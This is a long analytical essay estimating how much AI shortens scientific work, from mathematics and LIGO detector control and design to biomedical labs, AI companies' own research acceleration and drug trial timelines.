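Tao is more worried about the effect on mathematicians. In ETV Bharat's account, he compares using AI to solve a problem with having a machine lift your weights at the gym, because the effort makes a mathematician stronger. He also compares a finished proof to a marked path to a waterfall, which people follow without exploring the surroundings. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports that Tao fears young mathematicians will lose years of work when AI solves their problems first, and that companies are using mathematics mainly to test their models.

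On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Maynard and Hairer, published a statement criticizing the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group but said the group would not advise it on how fast to go.

As long as people still choose the questions and explain the answers, a shortage of well-trained mathematicians would slow the steps that AI has sped up least. Tao's gym comparison therefore matters unless the number of theorems is all that counts. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and studies Erdős problems in his spare time, is a more cheerful example. He takes ideas from language models, tries to understand them, and then writes simpler and more general proofs. He told Quanta Magazine that he now has more people to work with than before. But Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems,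 has stopped trying to solve them because he no longer sees any point.

### Theories about nature

Theoretical physicists can use the same loop to derive results and check theories for contradictions. OpenAI's October announcement included results on whether quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. In November, OpenAI's *Science* announced a candidate definition of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, on a lattice. A lattice replaces continuous space with a grid of points, which lets a computer calculate quantities that the usual approximations can't handle.

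The time such work saves depends on what physicists want to know. Experimenters have tested quantum chromodynamics for decades, so a proof that it is consistent strengthens a trusted theory without requiring a new machine. The October announcement also covered ways of completing the Standard Model. If several of these are consistent, physicists will need measurements to choose between them, as they do for quantum gravity.

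The Navier–Stokes equations illustrate the difference. The proofs show that the equations allow infinite speed, but the equations treat water as perfectly continuous, and real water consists of molecules. The equations would stop describing the water long before its speed became infinite. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the result does not make planes unsafe, because it does not affect the situations in which engineers use the equations. Finding out what a real vortex does at very small scales still requires measuring one.

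## AI applied to LIGO and other large instruments

Improving an instrument usually takes longer than checking a proof, because somebody has to test each change on a machine that other scientists are waiting to use. At LIGO, an AI system has steered some of the mirrors for little more than an hour in total, and another has designed dozens of detectors that nobody has built.

### Steadier mirrors

The pendulums that hold LIGO's mirrors block fast vibrations but let slow ones through. Sensors therefore measure how far the mirrors have tilted, and electromagnets tilt them back. This works well at frequencies below about 3 Hz. Between 10 and 30 Hz, the sensors' own noise is far larger than the mirrors' tilt, so the controller responds to that noise and shakes the mirrors. Physicists call this control noise. Christopher Wipf of Caltech, quoted by LIGO (2025), compares it to the faint hiss of noise-cancelling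 headphones in a quiet place.

A gentler controller would add less noise but might fail to hold the mirrors, because several hundred kilowatts of laser light push on them and make some of their tilting unstable. Engineers had spent more than a decade improving this compromise by hand. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) describe training a neural network to find a better one. The team, from Google DeepMind, Caltech and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and earns points for good results. They applied it to the tilting motion that was hardest to control.

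The researchers first measured how the detector at Livingston, Louisiana, responded to small pushes, and built a simulation from the measurements. About 50 processes then ran the simulation in parallel, in episodes of up to 17 simulated minutes. The program varied the ground shaking and mirror instability between episodes so that the network could not rely on one exact state of the detector.

At every step, the network got a score between 0 and 1 for keeping the mirrors aligned, another for adding little noise between 8 and 30 Hz, and another for adding little at higher frequencies. The reward $r$ was the product:

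$$r = c_{\text{aligned}} \times c_{\text{band}} \times c_{\text{high}}$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.08 but an average of 0.63. Multiplying the scores therefore keeps the network from making up for a low score on one goal with high scores on the others.

In August 2024, an early version of the controller ran on the real mirrors for 55 minutes and reduced the control noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of about 4. The widely reported reduction, by a factor of more than 30 across the band and up to 100 in parts of it, comes from an improved version that ran for a little over ten minutes on 5 December. Its measured pointing error was about three times as large as the old controller's, and the remaining noise was less steady, which could produce more false alarms in the search for signals. Buchli and colleagues consider the unsteadiness harmless at LIGO's present sensitivity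 but want to reduce it.

A thirtyfold reduction in control noise does not make LIGO thirty times as sensitive. Independent noises add up as squares:

$$n_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{n_{\text{control}}^2 + n_{\text{other}}^2}$$

If one controller supplied half of the total noise at some frequency, removing its noise would lower the total by only 13%. Reducing its noise by a factor of 30 or 100 would lower the total by almost as much, and then other noise would set the limit. For example, heat from the laser distorts the mirrors, and Physics World's *Thermal imaging technique helps overcome a major problem for gravitational-wave astronomy* (2026) describes a way to correct the distortion.

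Tracey and Buchli suggest in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth* (2025) that applying the method to all the mirror controls could help astronomers detect and study hundreds more events a year. LIGO currently finds a black hole merger about every three days, or about 120 a year. Even 200 more a year would require extending the detectors' range by about 40%. That seems optimistic, because control noise mainly hides signals from heavy black holes, which are strongest at low frequencies.

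So far, the method has not saved LIGO any time. Jan Harms of the Gran Sasso institute approached Google DeepMind about four years before the results came out, and in September 2025 the team was still planning longer tests. These tests use scarce detector time. If one knocks the mirrors out of position, the operators need 30 to 90 minutes to get the light resonating again. The mirrors also take hours to settle after their temperature changes, and the detector can't observe black holes while engineers measure its response. But once they have those measurements, the software can design the controller automatically, so the next controller should take much less than four years.

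In LIGO's history, this kind of help would have applied only to the later part of commissioning, because the team could measure the mirrors' response only with the old controller running. Without a controller, the mirrors' motion is unstable. If such networks had halved the four and a half years that Initial LIGO took to get from its first lock to its design sensitivity, the 43 years would have shrunk to just under 41, a speed-up factor of about 1.06. This assumes that Advanced LIGO would also have been ready earlier.

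AI might also help with the first lock. *Applying reinforcement learning to optical cavity locking tasks* (2025) reports a program that learned, in simulation, to bring a pair of mirrors into resonance. One of the simulated pairs had the properties of those at Virgo, the Italian detector. But a complete detector has several such pairs, which affect one another.

AI agents are easier to try out on smaller instruments. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), physicists at the University of Maryland describe using AI agents to commission a real NMR spectrometer, which studies materials through the response of their atomic nuclei to magnetic fields and radio waves. They got its frequency precise to about 1 Hz. *GRACE* (2026) mentions an agent at the Advanced Light Source, an American accelerator that produces X-rays, that turns requests in ordinary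 language into multi-stage experiments. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* reports that researchers at Fermilab, near Chicago, use AI to adjust the many controls of Mu2e, an experiment on muons. These uses save operators work, but only after an instrument has been built.

### Layouts that nobody had drawn

AI has gone furthest beyond earlier human work at the design stage. There are 3,420 ways to lay out an interferometer with three mirrors or beam splitters and two light sensors, and more than a billion with eight mirrors or beam splitters. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) wanted to search these layouts without trying them one by one.

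The starting layout was a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. A program can remove a mirror by gradually increasing its transparency until it lets all the light through. Choosing a layout then becomes a matter of adjusting a few hundred numbers, which computers are good at. A program called Urania ran about 1,000 searches in parallel, each making small changes that improved the simulated sensitivity. It also removed parts that made no difference.

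For a fair comparison, Krenn and colleagues let a computer tune Voyager, a proposed successor to the present LIGO detectors, for each scientific target. The best new layouts still did better. These are the largest gains in sensitivity within each range:

| Target | Frequencies | Over Voyager as planned | Over Voyager after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 | 2.2 |
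| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star collisions | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 | 5.3 |

For the earliest black holes, much of the gain came from tuning a layout that people had already designed. The average gains in sensitivity over the tuned Voyager are also smaller than the largest ones, at a factor of 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for neutron stars. A factor of 4.1 would increase the number of observable events almost 69-fold, but the physicists gave up half of the neutron star layout's sensitivity to make it simpler. If that loss applies across the whole range, the simpler version would observe only about nine times as many events as Voyager.

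Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how the software added a three-kilometer ring (apparently what Krenn and colleagues call a 3 km filter cavity) between the main interferometer and the light sensor. Light circulates in the ring before it reaches the sensor. Adhikari's team needed months to understand why this helped. They concluded that it probably used a principle for reducing quantum noise (photon noise plus the light's fluctuating push on the mirrors). Russian physicists had worked out the principle decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in an experiment.

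Adhikari told the magazine that with this idea, LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive "all along". Because the number of detections grows with the cube of sensitivity, that would mean a third to a half more detections. The first detection would probably not have come much earlier, though, because Initial LIGO would still have been far too noisy and Advanced LIGO needed only days to make one.

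Simulations also leave out much of what makes detectors hard to build. Urania mostly minimizes quantum noise, which physicists can calculate exactly. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists ground vibrations, thermal motion of the suspensions and changes in local gravity among the effects the search does not yet include. The search also leaves out the noise from alignment controls that Deep Loop Shaping reduces. When Krenn and colleagues checked the thermal noise of their simplified layouts, they found it unacceptably high in those with very short distances between mirrors, and had to repeat the optimization with a minimum distance of 5 meters.

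According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, nobody has built any of the detector layouts, although the group's 40-meter laboratory could test the main idea of one of them on a small scale. Researchers have built some tabletop experiments. Quanta Magazine describes a design by Krenn's group for linking the quantum states of particles that have never met. Krenn at first thought the design must be wrong, but in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked. Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments*, which summarizes a September 2026 review in *Nature*, also reports that physicists have built some of the proposals in laboratories.

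Publication took longer than the computing. Urania's searches took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly two months on 1,000 processors. Krenn and colleagues released their paper in December 2023, and the journal published it 16 months later, in April 2025, according to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*.

Physicists are speeding up the calculations used to design detectors. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, train neural networks to replace much of the slow simulation. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) notes that such a network can help even if it is only accurate enough to rule out bad designs. In *ADAPT for Science* (2026), several AI agents search for designs together and test them in a simulator that also calculates which way to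 adjust each parameter. Faster searches would let designers account for more kinds of noise, which may be more useful than finishing a two-month calculation in a day.

New layouts could save years less directly. Most of the layouts that Krenn and colleagues studied would not need extreme changes to LIGO's sites or new vacuum tubes kilometers long. Caltech Experimental Gravity claims that the layout for neutron stars could make observations that would otherwise require arms tens of kilometers long. If that is right, an upgrade could replace a new observatory for this one purpose, with no need to find land, pass a budget or weld tubes. This is the most plausible way for present AI tools to shorten approval and construction, because the tools themselves work on design, control and data. Adhikari expects Deep Loop Shaping to help with LIGO-India too, but a better mirror controller could not have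 shortened that project's wait for a construction contract.

### Searching the data

LIGO's search software compares the data with signals that physicists have calculated in advance, a method called matched filtering. How clearly a signal stands out depends on its strength $h$ and the detector's noise $S$ at each frequency $f$:

$$\rho^2 = 4\int_0^\infty \frac{|h(f)|^2}{S(f)}\,df$$

If the noise is steady and random, and the calculated signal is right, this is the best any linear filter can do. AI can still make the search faster, cope better with irregular noise, and look for signals that nobody has calculated.

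None of this would have made much difference to the date of the first detection. Conventional software flagged the signal in three minutes. Checking the result and writing it up took another five months, and even if AI had done that work instantly, it would have saved about 1% of the 43 years. Faster analysis matters more now that astronomers want to point telescopes at neutron stars before they collide. Buchli and colleagues estimate that better sensitivity between 10 and 30 Hz could double the warning time.

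At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, far more often than experimenters can record. Fast electronics and software select which collisions to keep, and neural networks now do some of this selection. If better selection had doubled the rate at which physicists collected useful data on the Higgs boson, it would have saved about one year out of 28, because collecting the data took only a little over two years.

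Physicists can also use AI to look for patterns in data they already have. Rose Yu of the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that a model had found a symmetry central to Einstein's theories of relativity in collider data, without any prior knowledge of physics. Physicists had known about that symmetry for over a century, so the result was a test of the method rather than a discovery.

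### The next observatories

Three larger gravitational-wave observatories are in development. In January 2024, the European Space Agency approved LISA, a set of three spacecraft that will track one another with lasers, and planned to launch it in 2035. Planners have been aiming for the mid- to late 2030s for both the Einstein Telescope, an underground observatory in Europe, and Cosmic Explorer, an American observatory with arms up to 40 km long. Even if the Einstein Telescope opens in 2035, that will be 25 years after physicists described it in a 2010 design study.

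Researchers who apply AI to these projects mostly promise better observatories, not earlier ones. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) presents a program that adjusts the detectors and the analysis of their data together, in the hope of improving performance considerably at a fraction of the cost. The program is meant to help while the ground-based observatories are being developed. According to *Applying reinforcement learning to optical cavity locking tasks*, the Einstein Telescope should also benefit from faster design.

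These tools will be most useful if they produce results before engineers fix the size of the tunnels. A controller can be improved after an observatory opens, as at LIGO, but finding room underground for another three-kilometer ring is much harder.

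## Measured speed-ups in research work, and whether they add up

It will be many years before anyone can measure how much AI shortens the building of a gravitational-wave detector. Most research projects are much shorter, and people have already measured how much faster AI makes parts of them. Reported speed-up factors range from about 1 to several hundred, and much of the difference comes from which hours people counted.

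### Nine tasks in a biomedical project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a project into nine tasks: reviewing the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, getting ethics approval, running the experiment, analyzing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and getting it published. They count running the experiment as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive. They estimate that the AI of 2025 could make both kinds of work about twice as fast, and that far more capable AI could make physical work up to 25 times as fast and cognitive work up to 100 times as fast.

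The team based these numbers on 20 speed-up factors from 16 publications. Most of the factors were either below 3 or much higher, above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. The factor of 2 represents the low group, and 25 and 100 are cautious values from the high group. So the upper bounds are roughly what somebody has already reported for some task under good conditions. They do not follow from any law of biology or computing, and better AI could exceed them.

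To see what the factors would do to a whole project, Hebenstreit and colleagues imagine one of 36 months. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments, 3 of which nobody can shorten because cells or animals need the time:

$$T = \frac{24}{s_{\text{cognitive}}} + \frac{9}{s_{\text{physical}}} + 3$$

The last row of the table changes their example by assuming that 8 of the 24 cognitive months are really waiting:

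| Scenario | Cognitive work, months | Experiments, months | Total | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 12 | 36 | 1 |
| Both kinds of work 2 times faster | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Only cognitive work faster, 100 times | 0.2 | 12 | 12.2 | 3 |
| Cognitive 100 times, physical 25 times | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 10 |
| The same, with 8 months of waiting | 8.2 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 3.1 |

A delay of eight months is realistic. By the averages the review cites, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days, and a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) takes another 199 days to appear in a journal. People spend hardly any of this time working. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent about six hours on each review. A reviewer who worked a hundred times faster would save less than six hours of the 17 weeks. To cut the rest of the delay, editors would have to change how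 journals work, for instance by letting AI do the reviewing.

The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led to publication in leading journals. These projects had taken 72 months on average, with 73% of that time spent on cognitive tasks. Most of the researchers thought the upper bounds were too high for the central parts of the work, including all seven who answered about designing experiments, seven of eight for forming hypotheses, and seven of eight for running experiments. They had fewer doubts about paperwork. Four of seven found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for ethics approval, as did four of eight for writing. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another had to wait three months after a treatment to see its effect. All eight expected that the scientific community's ability to absorb new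 tools would limit progress at least moderately.

Eight people is a very small sample, and they answered before the 2026 models came out. Their doubts about hypotheses already look too strong, because Google's Co-Scientist quickly found the explanation of antibiotic resistance that had taken a team of microbiologists years to work out. What they said about experiments has held up better, since an effect that takes three months to appear will still take three months with a newer model.

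### Where the largest factors come from

Many of the highest speed-up factors come from comparing a program's running time with somebody else's estimate of how long people take. PaperQA2, a system that searches and summarizes scientific papers, wrote encyclopedia-style articles in about 8 minutes each. Human editors say such an article takes them 10 to 40 hours, which makes the machine 75 to 300 times faster. An AI agent took 5 minutes to run a standard analysis of gene activity, compared with the 10 to 12 hours that two service laboratories report for such jobs. Neither comparison timed people and machines on the same job, and the machine times do not include the time somebody needs to check the result.

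Speed-ups for ordinary office work are far smaller. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite factors of 1.3 for consulting, 1.7 for professional writing and 2.2 for a programming task. The programming figure comes from the company that sells the tool.

A single project can also give very different speed-ups, depending on whether they are based on the actual time or the team's estimates of what was possible. One team took six months, including shipping delays, to engineer proteins with AI. Such work usually takes 6 to 12 months, so the speed-up was a factor of 1 to 2. The team thought better planning could cut the time to two months, and that a laboratory running without interruption might need only one or two weeks, which would be 15 to 50 times faster than usual.

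One company in the review runs a cloud laboratory, where customers send their experiments to robots over the internet. It claims to produce publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, a factor of 90, and to have cut the average time to publication from 1.96 years to one year, a factor of 2. Both figures are the company's own, but they are consistent with each other if a project needs about four rounds of data. Faster data would then save about a year, and the remaining year would go to the rest of the work.

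### Robots that work all night

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. One automated chemistry system in the review did 688 experiments in 8 days. They would have taken 344 days by hand, at half a day each, so the system was about 43 times as fast.

But the system handled 16 samples at a time. If it ran full and never stopped, each batch took about four and a half hours, slightly longer than the half working day a chemist needs for one experiment. The whole gain came from doing many experiments at once and from working 24 hours a day instead of 8:

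$$16 \times 3 \times 0.9 \approx 43$$

The last number is below 1 because each experiment was a little slower. If the 688 experiments are independent, the answer comes 43 times sooner. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the 16 places don't help and the factor falls to about 2.7. The gain also depends on the baseline, and was closer to tenfold when the researchers compared the robots with a partly automated laboratory.

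*The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025) cites another well-known example, the A-Lab at Berkeley, which processed 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as people do. Its team reported 41 new materials in 17 days, but people still had to check what the robots had made. In 2024, the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reviewed the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. The automatic analysis of the X-ray data was unreliable, and the predictions had neglected the disorder in real crystals, so many of the supposedly new materials were probably known ones.

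Even at full speed, such laboratories can't keep up with the software that proposes materials for them to make. Software can now predict millions of new crystal structures, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, but at the A-Lab's reported pace, making one million of them would take about 1,100 years. A thousand copies of the laboratory could do it in a little over a year, so more money could speed up this work, though it can't speed up an experiment on aging mice.

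### What Robin's two hours leave out

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems for biology: Google's Co-Scientist, and Robin, from the research laboratory FutureHouse. Robin looks for new uses for existing drugs. The preprint, *Robin* (2025), describes a search for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that can destroy a person's central vision. Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. It then analyzed the test results and used them to choose further drugs. The best was ripasudil, an existing eye drug that nobody had proposed for this purpose.

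BestHub's *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min, Closing the AI‑Driven Research Loop* breaks down the claim that Robin is 200 times faster than people. According to the article, Robin read 551 papers in 30 minutes, which would take a person more than 800 hours, and finished the entire workflow in less than two hours. These numbers do not match, since 200 times two hours is only 400 hours, half of what the reading alone is supposed to take a person. The 800 hours also allow almost an hour and a half per paper, though a specialist would already know some of the papers and skim most of the others.

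More importantly, two hours cannot include the laboratory work. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that people named the diseases and ran the experiments. They also did some of the thinking. According to the preprint, the part of Robin that analyzes data depended heavily on instructions written by experts in the field. Clinical Laboratory International reports that its conclusions held up when human analysts went through the same raw data, but BestHub puts its accuracy in biostatistics at only 48%.

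Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe the system as joining all the intellectual steps in "one continuous workflow", but people spend weeks growing and testing cells between those steps. If the 800 hours (20 working weeks) are right and the cell experiments take 10 weeks, Robin shortens the project from 30 weeks to just over 10, a factor of almost 3. The 10 weeks are an assumption, since the published comparison leaves out the time for experiments. The project produces a candidate drug, which, as Nature Asia notes, still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials.

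The two *Nature* papers recommend similar improvements: closer connections to automated laboratories, better fact-checking, and access to negative results. Scientists seldom publish failed experiments, so an AI that has read every paper may still propose a drug that several laboratories have already tried without success.

### A randomized trial at the bench

None of these laboratory comparisons was a randomized trial, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one. It tested whether AI could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, including handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading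 AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

Four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the three core tasks. AI made a noticeable difference only in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without. The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner. In assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders for materials earlier but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

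So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers' pooled estimate is that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial also tested novices, with models now more than a year old. Trained biologists could gain more, because they would notice a wrong reagent, or less, because they already know how to grow cells. But the result is far from the factors of 25 and 100.

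### When the experiments run on chips

AI research should be much easier to speed up. Its experiments are programs that train and test models, so nobody has to grow cells or weld tubes, and its researchers get the best AI models before anyone else.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users.

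A success rate of 46% does not halve the work. Let $T$ be the time a person needs for a task, $q$ the agent's success rate, and $c$ the time the person spends instructing the agent and checking its work. If the person has to redo every failed task from the beginning, the speed-up factor for the person's time is

$$S = \frac{T}{c + (1-q)\,T}$$

For a three-hour task with half an hour of instructing and checking, the speed-up factor was about 1.1 in March and 1.4 in October. If checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would slow the work down. The formula underestimates the speed-up where people can repair a failed attempt, and it leaves out what they do while the agents work. By October, about two thirds of the researchers sometimes had at least four agents running at once.

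The success rates could also rise without better agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. People still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra attributed all of its central ideas to people, though one of them credited the coding agent Codex with identifying key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

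OpenAI warned in September, in an earlier report with the same main title, that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures of activity such as the amount of code or number of experiments. The tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time, and every experiment needs computing power. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the company had also bought many more chips.

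OpenAI's own numbers support the warning. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. OpenAI's version of an index that combines many benchmarks rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025. Epoch AI puts the longer trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress was perhaps 1.2 times as fast. The periods overlap, and most of the increase in agent use came too late to have had its full effect on the index, so the factor may well grow.

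At Anthropic, the measured acceleration is larger. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

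The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot examine the evidence properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks in general overstate AI's abilities, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show it handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends suggest.

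In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence.

A note from July by METR (2026) suggests why individual and overall gains differ so much. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same purpose. It may also make people over 20 times faster at writing code that they would not have bothered to write before, and that is worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. Research also needs computing power, which does not grow because a researcher works faster. The note guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. If progress $R$ depends on researchers' productivity $L$ through a fixed power,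 this guess implies

$$R = L^{0.55}, \qquad 3.5^{0.55} \approx 2, \qquad 12^{0.55} \approx 3.9$$

If the employees were really 12 times as productive, they should therefore have made progress almost four times as fast. The measured factor is about 2, so either they greatly overestimate their gains or limited computing power slows them more than the note assumes. Still, doubling the pace of a large company's research achieves much more than making a single task 100 times faster, and nobody has measured a comparable speed-up in a laboratory science.

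### From faster tasks to faster fields

In July 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published *Could AI slow science?*, an essay about what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially for more than a century, but by most measures, progress has stayed constant or slowed. They conclude that producing papers is not the bottleneck, so using AI to produce more of them would not remove what is holding progress back.

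Kapoor and Narayanan also think that AI could make the queue longer. Scientists have limited attention, so a good new idea is harder to notice when there are more papers. A model that predicts well can also help keep a wrong theory in use, as happened with the Earth-centered model of the planets.

One reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that discoveries get harder to make, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips and crops. If so, progress would have slowed even more without the additional research, and additional research by AI would help too. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence cannot rule this out, because both explanations predict growing effort with constant progress. One can also dispute the measures of progress, as critics of Bloom and colleagues do. A third reply is that AI can also help at the bottleneck, by checking proofs and looking for errors in papers.

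The paradox seems weakest where researchers can quickly find out which ideas work. At Anthropic, production and progress rose together, probably because anyone can test a change to a model within days. In a field where it takes ten years to find out which of a hundred papers was right, another hundred may not help.

The largest study of scientists' output, published in *Nature* in January 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues, fits this picture. It covered 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But AI research covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, and follow-up papers engaged with one another 22% less. The threefold difference does not measure how much AI speeds up research, because ambitious scientists with well-funded laboratories may be more likely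 to use AI. Most of the papers were also published before today's chatbots existed.

The 5% narrowing in the range of subjects is small, but its likely cause matters for projects like LIGO. AI is most useful in subjects that already have plenty of data, so it draws researchers to them. In 1972, there were no usable data on gravitational waves, and a young physicist choosing a subject by how many papers AI could help produce would have chosen a different one.

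Software shows more clearly how gains shrink before they reach a finished product, because programmers leave a record of nearly every step. According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, a release would be 1.3 times faster overall if coding took 36% of the time and became 2.8 times faster while every other step stayed the same. That share is believable, with the rest going to decisions, testing and review. Downloads did not rise as much as releases, so users may have gained even less.

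In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or results of a study that had appeared to trace the same path from ideas to products in laboratory science, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which an MIT doctoral student released in late 2024, claimed that a large American company had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in random order. With AI, they supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. Before MIT's announcement, well-known economists had praised the paper and newspapers had reported it widely. The numbers had been easy to believe because they shrank at each step towards a product, as anyone who knew about bottlenecks would have expected.

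## Drug development, where trials set the pace

Drug companies have to register most of their trials, and regulators date their decisions, so medicine has unusually good records of how long an idea takes to become a product. AI has already cut years from the search for new drugs, but most of the development time goes into testing them on people.

### Sixteen years, and fifteen candidates per success

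Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, then find a molecule that acts on it and test the molecule on animals. Three phases of human trials follow. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Phase I tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II looks in up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients.

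The durations before trials in this table come from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The later ones come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, which gives data for 2011–2020, and the success rates for 2014–2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*:

| Stage | Years | Share that succeed | Left of 100 that enter trials |
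|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | | |
| Animal testing | 1 | | |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 47% | 47 |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 28% | 13 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 55% | 7.2 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 92% | 6.7 |
| Total | 16 | 6.7% of those that enter trials | |

One in 15 drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and a successful drug spends about two thirds of its 16 years of development in trials and review.

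Trials have also become longer. Drugs approved between 2005 and 2009 had spent an average of 6.4 years in clinical development. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, put the figure at 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. The two counts may use different definitions, but they give no sign that AI has made the whole process faster.

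*Six decades of evidence* finds that between 80% and 91% of drugs have failed in trials since the 1960s, and attributes about 77% of the reported failures to biology. Companies drop some other drugs because a rival has a better one. Norstella reports that Phase I success has fallen from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%, partly because companies now use biomarkers (measurable signs of what a drug is doing in the body) to stop hopeless projects early. A lower Phase I success rate can therefore save money if it means fewer drugs fail in later trials.

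### What a trial waits for

A trial that started in September 2026 shows how long it can take to test a drug. The drug, rentosertib, is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. About 320 patients at 47 centers in China will take the pill or a placebo for a year. The trial's registry entry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, about 37 months after the start.

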